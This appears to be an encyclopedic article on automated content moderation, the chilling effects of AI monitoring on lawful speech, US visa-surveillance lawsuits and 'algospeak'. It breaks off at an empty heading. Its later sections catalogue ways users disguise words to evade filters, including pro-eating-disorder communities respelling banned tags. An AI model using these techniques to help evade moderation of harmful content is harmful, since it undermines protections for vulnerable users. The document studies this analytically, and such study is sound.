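# Self-censorship and changes in speech under automated AI monitoring

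## How automated monitoring works and what counts as self-censorship

Automated monitoring uses software to read or listen to what people say and write, and to flag, score, hide or report some of it. Social media companies run it on posts and videos, makers of AI assistants run it on chats, and some schools and employers run it on messages and documents. Self-censorship is holding back or changing something one would otherwise have said or looked up, for fear of the consequences. People may self-censor when they know or suspect that a machine will read their words.

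Spam filters and lists of banned words are as old as commercial content moderation, the work of enforcing a platform's rules. Automation expanded greatly in 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of human moderators while people spent more time online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked companies at the time to treat the extra automation as temporary, but in July 2026 it described automation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. According to company figures reported by IT-Online, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and automated detection accounted for 178.0 million of those removals.

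### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is software that compares each post with a list of forbidden terms and flags any match. It is fast and cheap, and it reliably finds a slur or the name of a drug in its usual spelling. It misses a threat built from ordinary words, such as "I know which school your daughter goes to", and it flags a news report or a victim's account that repeats a forbidden term. Companies add likely misspellings to their lists, and users respond with algospeak, altered words and symbols meant to evade the software. Words with several meanings also cause trouble. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) recounts that Meta admitted to its Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its moderation decisions, that its platforms moderated the Arabic word "shaheed" more than any other. "Shaheed" can mean "martyr" but has other uses.

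Matching software finds copies of pictures, video and sound that somebody has already judged. It turns each file into a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known files. YouTube released such a system for copyright in 2007, and Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built PhotoDNA for images of child sexual abuse in 2009. Matching can find a known file or a near copy whatever the caption says, but it cannot find a new image. A match also does not show why someone posted the file, so an archivist who uploads an extremist clip as evidence of a crime produces the same match as a recruiter.

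A classifier is a trained model that scores a piece of content for the chance that it breaks a rule. People label many examples as violating or harmless, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The model then scores each new post, and the company chooses the threshold for taking action. Because the model has learned patterns, it can catch wording and images that no list contains. It does worse when a post breaks a rule by implication. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by TikTok researchers, reports that video classifiers reliably flag explicit harm but often miss subtle misinformation and suggestive imagery.

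Classifiers also inherit the gaps in their training examples. Internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed, according to EFF, that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". The phrase most plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes. If it meant that the software deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, the record would be far worse, as the arithmetic below shows.

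Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest monitors. An operator can give the model a post and a rule written in plain words, then ask whether the post breaks the rule. Wang and colleagues restricted their model's answer to "yes" or "no" and used the probability it assigned to each as a score. They could then adapt the system to a different task by rewriting the question, without retraining the model. Such a model can interpret a caption together with its picture or distinguish a quotation from an endorsement, which a word list cannot do.

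Meta and the co-chairs of its Oversight Board disagree about how well these models handle disguised speech. Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and wrote that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt to fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, replied in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the plan but wrote that AI systems still struggle with "sarcasm, humor and coded language", and warned of bias and of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Meta's evidence comes from its own early tests, and its strongest figures are for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the models misread political jokes.

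Large platforms now use all four together. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes software that checks each item before it is published, using keyword lists, hashes from child-protection organisations, and models for images, audio and text. It also reports that the company has started to add language models. At Meta, language models had replaced half of the requests for human review by mid-2026, and the company planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. AI assistants use similar tools. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists real-time classifiers, blocklists, hash matching and human review.

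### What may follow a flag

A flag affects the speaker only through the action the company takes in response. TikTok removes a video automatically when its software identifies a violation of a clear rule, such as the one on nudity, with high confidence. Otherwise a human moderator decides. In 2024, more than 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed had no views when it was removed.

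Removal is the most visible outcome. A company can also downrank a post, showing it to fewer people without taking it down, and users call this shadow banning when the author is not told. TikTok can make a video ineligible for the "For You" feed, its main stream of recommendations, and says that it lets people appeal this. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, counts demotion and loss of income as moderation, alongside removal and account suspension. TikTok reported a rise in warnings and withdrawn earnings on live streams in early 2026, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Over 884,000 Kenyan TikTok videos removed in three months over violations*.

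Repeated or severe violations can lead to a ban. The most serious outcome is a referral, in which a company chooses to pass a user's messages to the police without being ordered to. TikTok's stated test for a referral is a "specific, credible, and imminent threat" of death or serious injury. Meta says that people will keep a key role in decisions about reports to law enforcement.

Users do not always learn which of these has happened to them, or why. In Europe, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is meant to fix this by requiring a hosting company that restricts content to give the user a specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). A user who gets no such notice has to guess. Researchers call these guesses about how an algorithm works folk theories, and people act on them whether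 or not they are right.

### Self-censorship, the chilling effect and four responses

A chilling effect occurs when fear of being watched or punished deters people from lawful speech or information seeking. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account in 1978, attributing the effect to fear of legal punishment. Later writers added fear of losing one's privacy as a cause.

The chilling effect and self-censorship overlap but are not the same. Someone who deletes a draft death threat for fear of detection has censored himself, but no lawful speech has been deterred, and most people would consider the monitoring a success. When software blocks a finished post, the company is censoring the author. The author self-censors if he then softens his next post or doesn't write it.

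In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Jonathon Penney says the standard account of chilling effects is too narrow because it looks only for missing speech. He argues that people who feel watched mostly go on speaking and acting, but in ways that fit what they take the social norm to be. Much of what follows depends on this difference, so it helps to distinguish four responses to monitoring. Suppose a man wants to tell his followers about his brother's suicide but believes that the platform penalises posts on the subject.

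- **Silence.** He writes nothing, or deletes the draft. Not searching for information counts as silence too.
- **Substitution.** He tells the story but writes that his brother "unalived" himself.
- **Moving to another channel.** He tells it in a private group, by phone or on another platform.
- **Conformity.** He posts what he thinks the monitor wants, perhaps a cheerful message about seeking help, and leaves out his anger at the hospital.

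One person may use several of these forms of self-censorship in a week. They also affect the audience differently. With substitution, only readers who do not know the code may miss the meaning, while conformity produces a post that looks like free expression but leaves out the writer's point.

Silence is the hardest of the four to observe because it leaves no text. Researchers can count how often "unalive" appears, sometimes follow people to the place they moved to, and compare conforming posts with what the same people say in private. But a platform has no record of the videos that people decided not to make, as it does of those it removed. Posts on a subject may also drop because people are bored with it or afraid of their relatives, so showing that monitoring caused the silence requires a credible estimate of what people would have said without it. Researchers usually get this estimate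 by comparing behaviour before and after an announcement, running an experiment, or asking people directly and trusting their answers.

### Why a good classifier produces mostly false alarms

Lawful speakers might have something to fear from a monitor that works well, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people send a billion messages a day and that 1 in 100,000 is a real threat. A classifier catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

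| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless messages | 999,990 | 998,990,010 | 999,990,000 |
| All messages | 1,009,890 | 998,990,110 | 1,000,000,000 |

Of about 1.01 million flags, 9,900 are right. That is just under 1%. The general rule, with *p* for the share of messages that are threats, *r* for the share of threats caught and *f* for the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, is:

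share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result is so low because *f* is a hundred times larger than *p*. If one message in ten were spam, about 99% of the flags from a spam classifier with the same error rates would be correct. For half of the threat flags to be correct, the threat classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000.

Kayyali explains why a company's headline figure can hide all this. Recall is the share of real violations that the software catches, here 99%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 1%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 99.9%, though a program that never flagged anything would score 99.999%. A company could truthfully advertise its recall or accuracy even if 99 in 100 flags fell on people who had threatened nobody. If the leaked Arabic figure is read as a share of deletions,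 it corresponds to a precision of 23%.

An ordinary speaker has reason to care about the chance that her own harmless message will be flagged, not about precision as such. In the example, that chance is one in a thousand. The classifier separates threats from harmless messages well, since it is 990 times as likely to flag a real threat. But if she sent 30 harmless messages a day, she would get about 11 false flags a year, assuming errors affected everyone equally.

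Mistaken flags are not spread evenly across users. Platforms have often admitted to error rates of 10–20%, and Kayyali expects these errors to cluster on groups and languages far from the "average" user the tools were built for. In the example, someone who writes about shootings or jokes about murdering a colleague would draw far more than 11 flags, and someone who writes about gardening almost none. Whether caution is sensible depends on the consequences of a flag. Most people can ignore the loss of a few views. But if a flag carries a small chance of a police visit or of losing an account that provides someone's income, dropping the joke is a sensible precaution, especially for a speaker who cannot find out the real odds.

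### What a second review changes

Few platforms act on every flag, and a second stage of review can greatly reduce wrongful penalties. If a language model or a person checks the 1.01 million flagged messages, confirming 95% of the real threats and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless messages, about 9,400 real threats and 10,000 harmless messages remain. Nearly half of the confirmed flags are then correct. The harmless speaker's risk of a penalty falls from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, but about 500 more threats are missed.

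This assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic. The harmless messages that a classifier flags are the ones that most resemble threats, so the second reviewer will flag some of them too.

Wang and colleagues at TikTok built a system on this pattern. A lightweight filter compares each new video with a bank of known bad ones and screens out 97.5% of the traffic, and a language model judges only the rest. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, adding the language model raised precision, the share of actions that were correct, by 19%, and the system acted on 41% more content. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported that Meta has also used language models to clear posts that it is "highly confident" break no rule. This leaves human reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

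Human review of everything is expensive. At 30 seconds a message, reviewing the million flags in the example would take about 1,050 people working eight hours every day, which helps explain why companies use another model for the second check. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026), a study of software that detects misleading YouTube thumbnails, nonetheless recommends that people check flagged items before any penalty, since even a small share of false alarms can hurt legitimate creators. TikTok discovers some errors only after it has removed a video. It reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, equal to nearly 5% of the number it removed. It probably removed more than that by mistake, because some creators never appeal.

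A second stage of review protects people from wrongful penalties much better than it protects them from having their messages read. In the example, a million harmless messages a day still go to a reviewer. If that reviewer is a person, a stranger reads private messages that only software had processed before, which can make matters worse for people who fear exposure.

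## The dispute over whether monitoring silences lawful speech

Lawful speakers can have good reason to be careful around an automated monitor, because most of its flags for a rare offence are mistakes. Scholars and judges disagree about how many people hold back, and for how long. Many legal scholars, psychologists and civil liberties groups think monitoring deters a great deal of lawful speech across whole societies. Sceptics reply that the evidence is largely self-reported. American courts have often refused to hear people whose only complaint is that surveillance makes them nervous. Both sides developed their arguments in response to informants and wiretaps, and now apply them to software.

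### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

In 1975 the Stanford psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo ran one of the first experiments on whether monitoring silences lawful speech. They asked people for their views on marijuana law and told some of them that the police would see their statements, for training purposes. Of the people who expected this, 44% favoured legalisation, compared with 77% of the others. Those who expected the police to see their statements also reported more anxiety, and 31% of them asked the researchers for approval ("Is that all right?"), compared with 7% of the others.

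The threat changed which opinions people gave, but everyone in the experiment gave one, so a count of who spoke would have found no effect. The study is limited because the drug was illegal and the supposed audience was the police, a much stronger threat than software that checks a post for hate speech. A single session also cannot show whether people get used to being watched.

Frederick Schauer's account of deterrence starts with the fact that courts make mistakes. A reporter with a true but damaging story about a mayor may worry that a jury will wrongly find it false. She compares what she gains by publishing with the chance of a wrongful penalty multiplied by its severity, and drops the story if the gain is smaller. Schauer concluded that the law should favor the speaker, because silencing lawful speech is a worse mistake than letting some unlawful speech go unpunished.

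His reasoning gives a rough idea of where to expect a chilling effect. In the invented example of a billion daily messages, a harmless message had a one in 100,000 chance of being wrongly penalized after a second review. If losing her account would cost the sender $2,000, the expected cost of each message is two cents, and almost anyone would send it. A foreign student who thinks the same message could get him deported faces a far larger loss. So by Schauer's reasoning, ordinary content moderation should deter few people unless they overestimate the odds of a penalty.

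Penney objects that this account looks only for missing speech, and he calls it "empirically weak". He traces it to the legal scholarship of the 1970s, which borrowed from economics and largely ignored social norms. In his own theory, people who feel watched are often unsure what the watcher wants or what will get them into trouble, so they conform to what others approve of.

An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), which Penney cites, fits this theory. Stoycheff found that people who knew the government monitored them, and who accepted the monitoring as necessary, were less willing to voice an opinion online when they thought most others disagreed. Fear of the law alone would not explain why other people's disagreement mattered. But Stoycheff measured people's stated willingness to speak, and some might have spoken anyway.

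If a researcher treats both silence and continued talk as signs of a chill, no result could count against Penney's theory. The theory needs a definite prediction, and White and Zimbardo's experiment suggests that people will give opinions closer to the accepted view when they are monitored than in private.

Penney has since written a book, *Chilling Effects*, in which he lists surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority as mechanisms that add to one another. In its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. Dozens of police officers surrounded Ingram's flat in August 2020 over his use of a megaphone at a protest. Officers outside were looking at a facial recognition report containing a photo from his Instagram account. The authorities later dropped the charges, but Ingram says he has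 toned down his campaigning and is scared every day. The case is hard to use as evidence about software because all of Penney's mechanisms are present, and a siege by dozens of officers would have frightened Ingram however they had found him.

### From a data scandal to silence, step by step

The communication researchers Moritz Büchi, Noemi Festic and Michael Latzer (2022) set out a five-step model of how dataveillance's effects on individuals might become effects on a society. Dataveillance is the continuous, automated and unspecific collection and analysis of people's digital traces.

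1. An event such as a data scandal makes monitoring noticeable. The researchers call this a salience shock.
2. A person's sense of being watched rises.
3. She comes to think that posting or searching is more likely to have bad consequences, and she likes the idea of doing it less.
4. She intends to do less of it, and does less.
5. Over many people and many scandals, the normal level of free communication in the society falls.

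Researchers have good evidence for the early steps, in which people notice scandals and worry about them. In 2018 the press revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users. In a survey a few months later, which Penney describes, 79% of over 2,200 American social media users said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of their information.

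However, the model starts from what people notice, which can differ from how much monitoring takes place. A company could double its scanning in secret without making anyone more careful, and a false rumour about scanning could frighten millions. Even full confirmation of the model would therefore show only that publicity about monitoring reduces speech, not that more monitoring does.

People's behaviour tends to change less than their intentions. Büchi and colleagues build on the theory of planned behaviour, a standard psychological model in which attitudes shape intentions, which in turn shape actions. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ, and behaviour by only 0.36. If the same held for speech, people would cut back about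 half as much as they intended. Researchers have tried to observe actual changes in behaviour using Wikipedia traffic after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, and through studies in Switzerland and Kazakhstan.

Büchi and colleagues present the last step, a lasting fall across society, as a hypothesis. The size of the fall would depend heavily on whether people recover, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scandal makes half of all users feel more watched, half of those expect trouble, and 40% of those post a fifth less on sensitive subjects. Then 10% of users cut back, and posts on those subjects fall by 2%, a drop that normal weekly variation could easily hide. If the loss is permanent, ten scandals in a row leave posting on sensitive subjects 18% lower. If half of the lost ground comes back between scandals, the total loss levels off at about 4%. Nobody has followed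 the same people through enough scandals to know which is closer to the truth.

### Cheap inspection and slower social change

The strongest claim about AI comes from a 2026 essay by Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. They first argue that a government or company can now afford to inspect everyone. Computers have long recorded where people go, whom they contact and what they buy, but somebody still had to read the messages and work out what they meant, which AI can now do.

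This part of the argument is sound, because reading a billion messages a day at 30 seconds each would take about a million people working eight hours every day. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees at its height. Schneier and Penney describe the Stasi and the FBI's files on alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s as archaic by comparison.

Schneier and Penney then argue that societies need some unobserved rule-breaking in order to change their minds. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were both once illegal and considered immoral, then considered moral but still illegal, and finally considered moral and made legal. Schneier and Penney say this could happen only because a counterculture could experiment and show everyone else that morality could change. If AI catches every early experimenter, or frightens people out of trying, nobody can show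 this and the law stays as it is.

The history that Schneier and Penney use also supports an objection to their argument. Police raided gay bars for decades, and the FBI had informants in the Mattachine Society, an early American gay rights group, in the 1950s, but the movement grew anyway. Schneier and Penney could reply that most bars, letters and friendships escaped this surveillance. The disagreement is then about whether a movement needs places free from surveillance or only enough people willing to take a risk. The internet that the software monitors also gives isolated people a way to find each other that the Mattachine Society never had.

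Universal detection might even speed up reform. Marijuana laws survived for a long time partly because police caught few of the people who broke them, and those they caught were seldom well off. A system that fined every smoker, including legislators' children, might have turned voters against the law much sooner. This is as speculative as Schneier and Penney's prediction, which they acknowledge has "no real historical precursors". Their claim that AI makes inspection cheap is well supported, but they offer no measurements showing that cheap inspection deters experimentation on a large scale or that such deterrence slows moral change.

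Some people who favour surveillance agree with Schneier and Penney that it makes people conform. Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, the head of the technology company Oracle, predicting that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording and reporting. Ellison regards this as a benefit.

### The sceptics in court

The firmest statements of the sceptical position come from American court cases about who may sue. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

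In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), Arlo Tatum and other activists challenged the US Army's practice of sending agents to public meetings and keeping files on civilians' political activity after the riots of the late 1960s. They said that the mere existence of the system chilled their speech. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a "subjective" chill was not enough and that they needed to show a specific present harm or a threat of one. Their lawyer had weakened their case by conceding that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves. People whom the Army has frightened into silence are unlikely to sue it publicly, so the rule tends to exclude those with the strongest claim.

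The Court applied similar reasoning to electronic surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a 2008 law that allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Some of them had begun flying overseas to speak to clients and sources in person. The Court, again by five to four, said that the feared harm had to be "certainly impending" to give them standing. It noted that the harm would occur only if the government targeted the plaintiffs' contacts, used this particular law, obtained a judge's approval, succeeded in the interception and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations. The travel costs did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

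Snowden's leaks began just over three months later and showed that the government was collecting communications under that law on a very large scale. The plaintiffs' fears had been more reasonable than the majority allowed, and secrecy had kept them from proving it. Still, the judges who ruled against them had reason to worry that if nervousness gave people standing, almost anyone could sue over almost any government programme, and courts would end up supervising the intelligence services. Both decisions settled what a person must prove before a court will hear the case, not whether surveillance had chilled anyone's speech.

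Schauer gave the sceptics another argument when he conceded in 1978 that the chilling effect doctrine relies on assumptions about behaviour that nobody may ever be able to prove. He did not think this mattered much, since his case for protecting speakers rested on which legal mistake was worse. That is a reasonable way to choose a legal rule, but it doesn't help to establish how much speech a monitor has suppressed.

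### What people report and what they do

Much of the evidence for a broad chill comes from surveys, and one about the Cambridge Analytica scandal shows their weaknesses. Penney reports that 42% of the users surveyed said the scandal had changed their behaviour on Facebook. A quarter said they had censored their posts, 19% said they posted less, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. Respondents had to judge what had caused their own behaviour to change, which people do badly, and many had just read a great deal about why they should be worried.

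Facebook's reports to investors provide a rough check on the survey. The company reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2018, when the scandal broke, and the same number in the next two quarters. If a tenth of American users had left for good, the figure should have dropped by millions unless new users replaced them. Some respondents may have deactivated their accounts for a week and come back, and others may have told the survey what they meant to do. The user counts can't be used to check the quarter of respondents who claimed to be censoring their posts, because a cautious user still counts as a daily user.

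The same survey found that 82% censored themselves on social media because of privacy concerns. The figure must be so high because it includes ordinary precautions, such as not announcing a holiday while the house is empty. It therefore does not show how many people withheld an opinion.

Economists have found a similar gap between what people say and what they do in other settings. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) reported that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology handed over their friends' email addresses for a free pizza, regardless of how much they had said they valued privacy. People who say they value privacy may give it up to avoid a small inconvenience. But an email address reveals little, and someone who trades one for pizza may still refuse to discuss Gaza under her own name.

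Sceptics can also point to the volume of speech. TikTok's removal figures imply that its users still upload more than 30 billion videos a quarter, even though software checks each one first. But this total cannot show which subjects people avoid, because cooking videos could multiply while videos about a war disappeared.

Surveys can also understate the chilling effect. The most frightened people are the least likely to answer questions about what they are afraid to say, and people who have drifted towards safer opinions may not have noticed. Sceptics are right that self-reports cannot measure the size of the effect, but this does not show that the effect is small.

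### Lawsuits over the monitoring of visa holders

Since 2025, several American lawsuits have tested these arguments against a much clearer threat. The Trump administration has said openly that it looks at noncitizens' online speech and will revoke visas over it. *Laird* left room for such a case because the Court distinguished the Army's files from powers to regulate, forbid or compel. A government that can detain and deport people has all three powers.

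Two documentary film organisations challenged a rule that requires nearly all visa applicants to register every social media handle they have used in the past five years, according to the Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio*. In June 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the organisations lacked standing. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the court said that even if the rule had injured them, they had not shown that winning the case would repair the injury.

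The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association filed *AAUP v. Rubio* in Massachusetts in March 2025 over the arrest and deportation of noncitizens who took part in pro-Palestinian activism. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), they said the government had used AI to flag speech critical of Israel under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The government argued that immigration law kept the court from hearing the case. Judge William Young rejected that argument and held a two-week trial in July 2025.

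The evidence of self-censorship was testimony. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* reports that students and faculty described censoring themselves. The Knight Institute, which represents the professors, says in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* that noncitizens pulled out of academic conferences and stayed home from protests. The plaintiffs also argued that American citizens could no longer hear what their noncitizen colleagues thought. Sworn testimony, open to cross-examination, is better evidence than a survey answer, but the plaintiffs chose the witnesses, and a handful of witnesses cannot show how common their experience was.

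On 30 September 2025 Judge Young found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and faculty for pro-Palestinian protest, and that its purpose was to chill such speech. He held that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In January 2026 he declared it unconstitutional and set it aside. He added a "sanction" that would let members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part. His finding is strong evidence that officials meant to silence people, but it does not establish how many people they silenced.

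The case also provides little evidence about AI itself. According to Duke Law's summary, the plaintiffs' post-trial brief described a "tiger team" at the Department of Homeland Security that reviewed thousands of posts and worked with private pro-Israel groups to flag more than 5,000 people. More than 300 students reportedly lost their visas in the first half of 2025. Officials and activists with a list could have done much of this without a language model. Software may have made people think the government would find any post they made, but the trial did not separate that fear from the fear of deportation.

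The appeal is fully briefed and awaits a date for argument. In AAUP (2026), its brief to the appeals court, the association defends the court's power to hear the case and argues that noncitizens keep their right to political speech even when they face deportation. The government could win on either point even if no one disputes that professors fell silent.

The *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, brought a related case in California. In its 2025 complaint, it said that noncitizen writers had turned down assignments about the war in Gaza and asked it to remove their old articles. Self-censorship rarely leaves such evidence, but a newspaper knows which stories its writers refused. In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled for the newspaper, writing that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take", as Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students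 based on speech unconstitutional*. The government appealed, and the appeals court agreed to expedite the case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

The case that deals most directly with automated monitoring is *UAW v. State Department*. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued in New York in October 2025. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions say that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for disfavoured opinions among visa holders and permanent residents. They say the opinions at risk include "hostile attitudes" towards American culture or institutions and remarks that make light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Penney's theory gives reason to worry about categories this loose, because nobody can be sure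 what they cover.

The unions allege every response to monitoring except the use of coded language. They say members have deleted accounts, erased old posts, made profiles private and stopped writing about certain subjects. They also say some members have given up union leadership posts or stayed away from union elections, and some prospective members have decided not to join. The unions add that citizens keep quiet too, to protect noncitizen relatives and friends. Balkinization (2025), a blog on constitutional law, took up the same point after the Massachusetts ruling and suggested that the administration could one day use tax audits against its critics in the same way. The trial did not test that prediction.

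In March 2026 the government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the unions' case for lack of standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He refused on 1 October 2026, writing that the threat would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" and that it was "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to limit what they say. EFF, which helps represent the unions, quotes the passage in *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026).

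In *Laird*, the Supreme Court treated a chill as a private feeling, but Judge Hellerstein treated it as a sensible response to a credible threat, and therefore as a real injury. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he assumed that the unions' allegations were true. He has not found that the AI system works as they describe or that any particular number of people went quiet, and the unions still have to prove both.

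### What would change each side's mind

People who believe monitoring broadly chills lawful speech should expect the effect to last. If lawful posts on sensitive subjects fell after each new revelation about monitoring but recovered within a few weeks, the fifth step of Büchi and colleagues' model would be wrong, even though the first four had occurred. Penney would have reason to reconsider if monitored people expressed the same range of opinions in public as in private. Schneier would too if unpopular causes kept gaining public supporters as fast as before in places where AI had made inspection cheap.

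Sceptics already discount surveys, so they would need to see records of what people do. A large and lasting drop in lawful speech among monitored people, but not among similar unmonitored people, should persuade them. Researchers would have to check that the missing speech had not moved to private groups. To show that the software itself has an effect, they would also need to compare people who face the same penalty but different chances of a machine finding their posts.

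The visa cases could supply part of this evidence. Noncitizen and citizen graduate students share the same departments and live through the same campus politics, but the government can deport only the noncitizens. If noncitizens' public posts about Gaza fell by 40% after the arrests of March 2025 and citizens' fell by 15%, the 25-point difference would be a fair first estimate of the effect of the deportation threat. That estimate would be too low if, as the unions say, citizens also kept quiet to protect their friends.

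Such a study would need archives from before people deleted their accounts and records of who is a citizen. None of the three unions collects that information, and asking for it now would probably frighten the members whose silence they are trying to prove.

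## The view that people change their words and keep talking

Linguists and researchers who interview people about the videos they post study the speech that remains under monitoring, while surveys, experiments and lawsuits mostly concern how much lawful speech is lost. These linguists and interviewers find that many people still discuss sex, race, war and death on platforms where software checks every post, often in words altered to get past it. On this view, most monitored people adapt, and do so together, copying and improving each other's codes and eventually using them for fun.

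### Coded speech before TikTok

Chinese internet users were changing their words to get past censors long before anyone coined the term "algospeak". Platforms in China block posts that contain politically sensitive terms, but thousands of Chinese characters share a few hundred syllables, so writers can easily replace a forbidden character with another that sounds the same. The Chinese for "narrow-necked bottle", for example, sounds almost like the name of President Xi Jinping, as Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) note in *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012), a study of Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to Twitter, describes writers who used look-alike characters and coined euphemisms to defeat keyword filters. These substitutions also cause problems for software that must first split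 a sentence into words, since Chinese has no spaces between them. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that generated sound-alikes chosen so that a censor searching for them would also catch large numbers of unrelated posts.

In 2012 Instagram stopped people from searching for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how users had responded. Users had respelled the tags in increasingly elaborate ways, until 17 restricted tags had 672 variants between them. Communities that used the variants showed 15–30% more participation and support for disordered eating. Chinese writers get round a ban on political speech in much the same way,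 so this inventiveness is not always something to admire. The researchers found the posts by searching for tags, so the later data leave out anyone who left or dropped the subject because of the restrictions. The study is therefore good evidence that the people who stayed adapted, but weak evidence about how many stayed.

### How people make algospeak

In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), the linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett sorted TikTok creators' techniques for disguising words into seven categories.

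| Technique | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-letter characters | Puts numbers, symbols or emoji in place of letters or words | "str8" for "straight" |
| Sound changes | Alters a sound but keeps the word recognisable | "seggs" for "sex" |
| New word forms | Adds an ordinary prefix or ending where English does not normally use it | "unalive" for "kill" |
| Replacement words | Substitutes another word or phrase, with or without a link in meaning | "blank Google Doc" for a white person |
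| Deliberate spoonerisms | Swaps the first sounds of two words | "blink in lio" for "link in bio" |
| Rereading the spelling | Treats letters or initials as parts of other words | "LeG BooTy" for "LGBT" |
| Matching the rhythm | Picks a word with similar sounds, syllables and stress | "hydrophobic" for "homophobic" |

Most of these techniques reuse patterns that English speakers already know. Changing "sexy" to "seggsy" turns a *ks* sound between vowels into *gz*, the sound most people give the "x" in "exam". A viewer who has never seen "seggsy" can work out its meaning from the sentence, while a program that compares each word with a list finds no match. Replacing letters with numbers goes back to early online forums, where people called it leetspeak.

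TikTok creators can disguise a word in a video's text, speech or pictures. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), a University of Amsterdam study, sorts the techniques they use in all three. It treats these techniques as a possible new register, a way of using language that suits a particular situation, as legal prose does. The study uses the word "potential" because creators keep changing their techniques as TikTok's features and their own ideas about moderation change.

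Some techniques involve no new words. In the essay *@lgosp3@k*, erynn young describes creators who mouth a word silently, spell it out, make an associated noise or replace it with a gesture. Others borrow a word from another language, such as the French "phoque" (seal), which sounds like an English swear word. A creator in a swimsuit may leave the picture unchanged but add the false caption "fake body", on the theory that software will not penalise nudity it classifies as unreal.

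In young's view, the techniques matter more than the vocabulary, because TikTok can add a word to its filters once it becomes popular, and creators can then use the same technique to make another. TikTok creators told researchers in 2022 that the software soon learned to recognise "s3x", that "seggs" lasted longer, and that entirely new words worked better than respellings. young also worries that articles about algospeak may help companies detect it. A language model that judges a whole sentence can probably work out "seggs" much as a viewer does, so creators have less of an advantage over it than they had over word lists. But it could also recognise that a video about contraception breaks no rule, and the creator would then have no reason to use a code.

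### What creators say about their reasons

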